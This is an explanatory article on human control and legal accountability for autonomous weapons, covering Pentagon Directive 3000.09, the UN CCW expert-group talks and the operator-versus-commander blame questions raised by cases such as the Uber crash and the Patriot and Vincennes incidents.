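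Israel preferred a text that addressed the legal outcome without requiring a particular way of making the decision. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, the mission plan and limits set before use.

Norway's reading seems the most workable. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drone in the example may search for an hour. The longer a weapon operates where conditions can change, the stronger the argument that choosing one without an abort command was a failure to take precautions, especially if the commander had another drone that could be recalled. For a gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea, reassessing in the last four seconds would add almost nothing, so the duty falls mainly on whoever decides to switch the gun to automatic.

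The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander without an abort command could control the effects by setting a small zone and a short timer. An investigator looking into the bus attack would therefore start with the commander's map, because the commander should have expected a bus if a bus route ran through the zone.

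The UN draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would have placed a duty even earlier. It would have required states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

### What the Pentagon requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, took effect in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and the judgement can come before the weapon is switched on. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

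The directive requires controls that trained operators can understand, that show the state of the system, and that give clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. It sets no limit on how long deactivation may take. Supervised autonomous weapons, which it calls operator-supervised, must be designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur, including when the system fails.

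That definition depends on the amount of damage, not the seconds available. A gun might meet it if the operator can halt it after one fairly harmless burst, but a launcher whose first mistake could destroy an airliner would also need a workable veto or abort. Designers therefore have to decide how much damage is acceptable before they can say whether a weapon counts as supervised.

The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 version of the directive by early December 2026. In July, as the Pentagon pushed to put AI into more weapons, Tan was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions, though not an overhaul. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition but note that there is still no accepted test for whether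 a particular weapon is fully autonomous.

Part of the difficulty is that "select" can be read in more than one way. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and it is usually exempt from the senior-level review that autonomous weapons need. A commander who orders a drone to attack "the tanks in this zone" could claim to have selected a group. A critic could answer that the commander only described a type of object and left the drone to find one.

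The chair of the UN expert group agreed with the critic when the same problem came up there. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that a specific group means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon determines which objects fit, it counts as autonomous. This explanation applies to the UN text and doesn't bind the Pentagon. Under it, the drone in the bus example would be autonomous, and a US drone of that kind would usually need approval from senior officials, which would give an investigator more people to question.

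### The UN talks

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. For much of the negotiations, the group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked governments in 2025 whether this phrase allowed people to exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If it did, a crew could meet the requirement by writing a firing rule a week before the attack.

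Governments also disagreed about whether the phrase described an existing duty or created a new one. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By the time the group adopted its report in September 2026, the text referred to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this change because it thought the old order suggested continuous supervision. Pakistan had objected that "control" without "human" before it might let a machine control itself.

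The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network, a sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and another machine may fire. These roles can change between engagements, so the combination that counts as the weapon can change too, and it may not always be possible to define it in advance. An investigator might find it equally hard to establish who had been operating it.

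Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress governments had made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. But Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript.

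On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. Until they reach one, anyone trying to establish responsibility for the bus has to rely on existing law.

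### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described in 2019 how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. This can happen even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

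One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the order to close had been sent. Official investigators found faults in the design and the training, but many accounts treated the accident mainly as operator error.

A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the idea less neatly. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at a phone, and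 investigators thought she could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. She deserved some of the blame, but the company's choices had made her attention the last safeguard against a crash.

A weapon operator with half a second to act would be a much clearer case. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show signs of the same tendency. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for an officer whose order to get ready had caused a launch. The USS Gettysburg investigation criticized people up and down the chain of command, which reduces the risk that one person is blamed for an equipment fault.

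Supporters of human control often argue that it ensures somebody is responsible. Panama told the UN experts that human control helps to determine who would answer for a war crime. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that chains of command and control must always consist of people. But these arguments support only control that the operator can actually exercise. Putting a person at a console with no time to act gives investigators someone to blame without making the attack any safer.

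### Operator, commander, developer and state

Criminal law may treat the operator more leniently than the public does. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks what would have happened if the Patriot battery that destroyed a British Tornado had shot down a civilian aircraft instead. The civilian target matters because killing members of one's own side by mistake is generally not a war crime. An operator who recognised the machine's error and deliberately let it continue could be guilty, but one who trusted the machine too much might lack the intention or knowledge that the crime requires.

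The operator in the bus example recognised the error and wanted to stop it, so there is even less reason to convict. How guilty the operator feels doesn't determine whether they committed a crime.

The commander had more control, but is also hard to convict. Commanders can be guilty of war crimes committed by their subordinates if they should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent them. This rule doesn't fit a drone, which is not a person and can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander was personally at fault. The International Criminal Court generally requires intention, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events, so a commander who only took a foolish risk might escape conviction. National military law can go further, because many armed forces punish negligence as a breach of duty.

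| | What they could change | How they might have to answer | What often prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The launch, if they took part in it, and later engagements | Military discipline, or a war crimes trial for deliberately letting an error continue | No time or means to stop the attack |
| Commander | The choice of weapon, its zone and its timer | Discipline for negligence, or a trial for knowingly attacking civilians | Taking a bad risk may not count as intention |
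| Developer | The design, the tests and the warnings to users | Contract penalties or a lawsuit | Legal protection for military suppliers |
| State | What it buys, how it trains crews and what orders it gives | Compensation to another state or to the victims | Victims may have to prove a breach, and often can't sue |

USS Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows how these routes can fail even when people decide to fire. The United States disciplined nobody on the ship. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars claims arising from combat. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal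 liability.

A state is often the easiest of the four to hold responsible, because it answers for the acts of its armed forces whether or not anyone identifies the guilty officer. It also controls most of the things that go wrong. Coco cites experiments in which, when a machine was wrong, people who had its help did worse than people who didn't. Armed forces have had this evidence since the 1990s, so they can't reasonably claim to be surprised when an operator trusts a faulty label. But a state is not automatically liable for every civilian death. If its forces took all feasible precautions and the drone still attacked the bus because of a fault nobody could have found, the state may not have broken any rule.

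### A chain with nobody guilty at the end

Many governments deny that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility, arguing that people always make the decisions that lead to an attack. Someone designs the weapon, others test and buy it, a commander sets its limits and an operator starts it. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, one of the points the UN group considered as a basis for consensus was that the laws of war impose duties on states and individuals, not machines. Britain told the group that looking too narrowly at one moment in a weapon's life could miss other important controls. In March 2026 the group's chair said some countries wanted new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps", as ThePrint reported, while the United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

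The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody it would be fair to blame for what a highly autonomous weapon does. The designers can't foresee everything it will do, the commander can't control its choice of target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

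Suppose that before the bus attack, the engineers had run 1,000 simulated engagements without a mistake, the officials who approved the drone had relied on those tests, the commander had good evidence that no civilians were near, and the operator had no abort command. Each of them contributed to the deaths, but none was clearly careless.

Armies already accept that a shell with a hidden defect can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. If the drone's fault was impossible to find, its victims are in much the same position. The argument is more worrying when several people each made a small mistake. The engineers may have left buses out of the tests because they expected commanders to avoid roads. The commander may have set the timer for an hour instead of 15 minutes because the engineers had tested the drone. Each relied on a check that somebody else wasn't making, and a court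 that tried them separately might acquit them all.

Armed forces can reduce this problem before a weapon goes into service. A named official could sign for each assumption, such as "there are no buses in the zone", and would have to ask who had checked it. A list of these signed assumptions would improve the unit-level accountability that supporters of meaningful human command propose, because investigators could see which part of the unit had failed. The official would need the power to refuse approval. Otherwise the signature would create another moral crumple zone, with the official blamed instead of the operator.

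The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody intended it. The passengers' families would not have to prove what a commander knew or how a neural network made its choice. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, but they would come from the organisation that chose the weapon, trained its crew and decided not to include an abort command.
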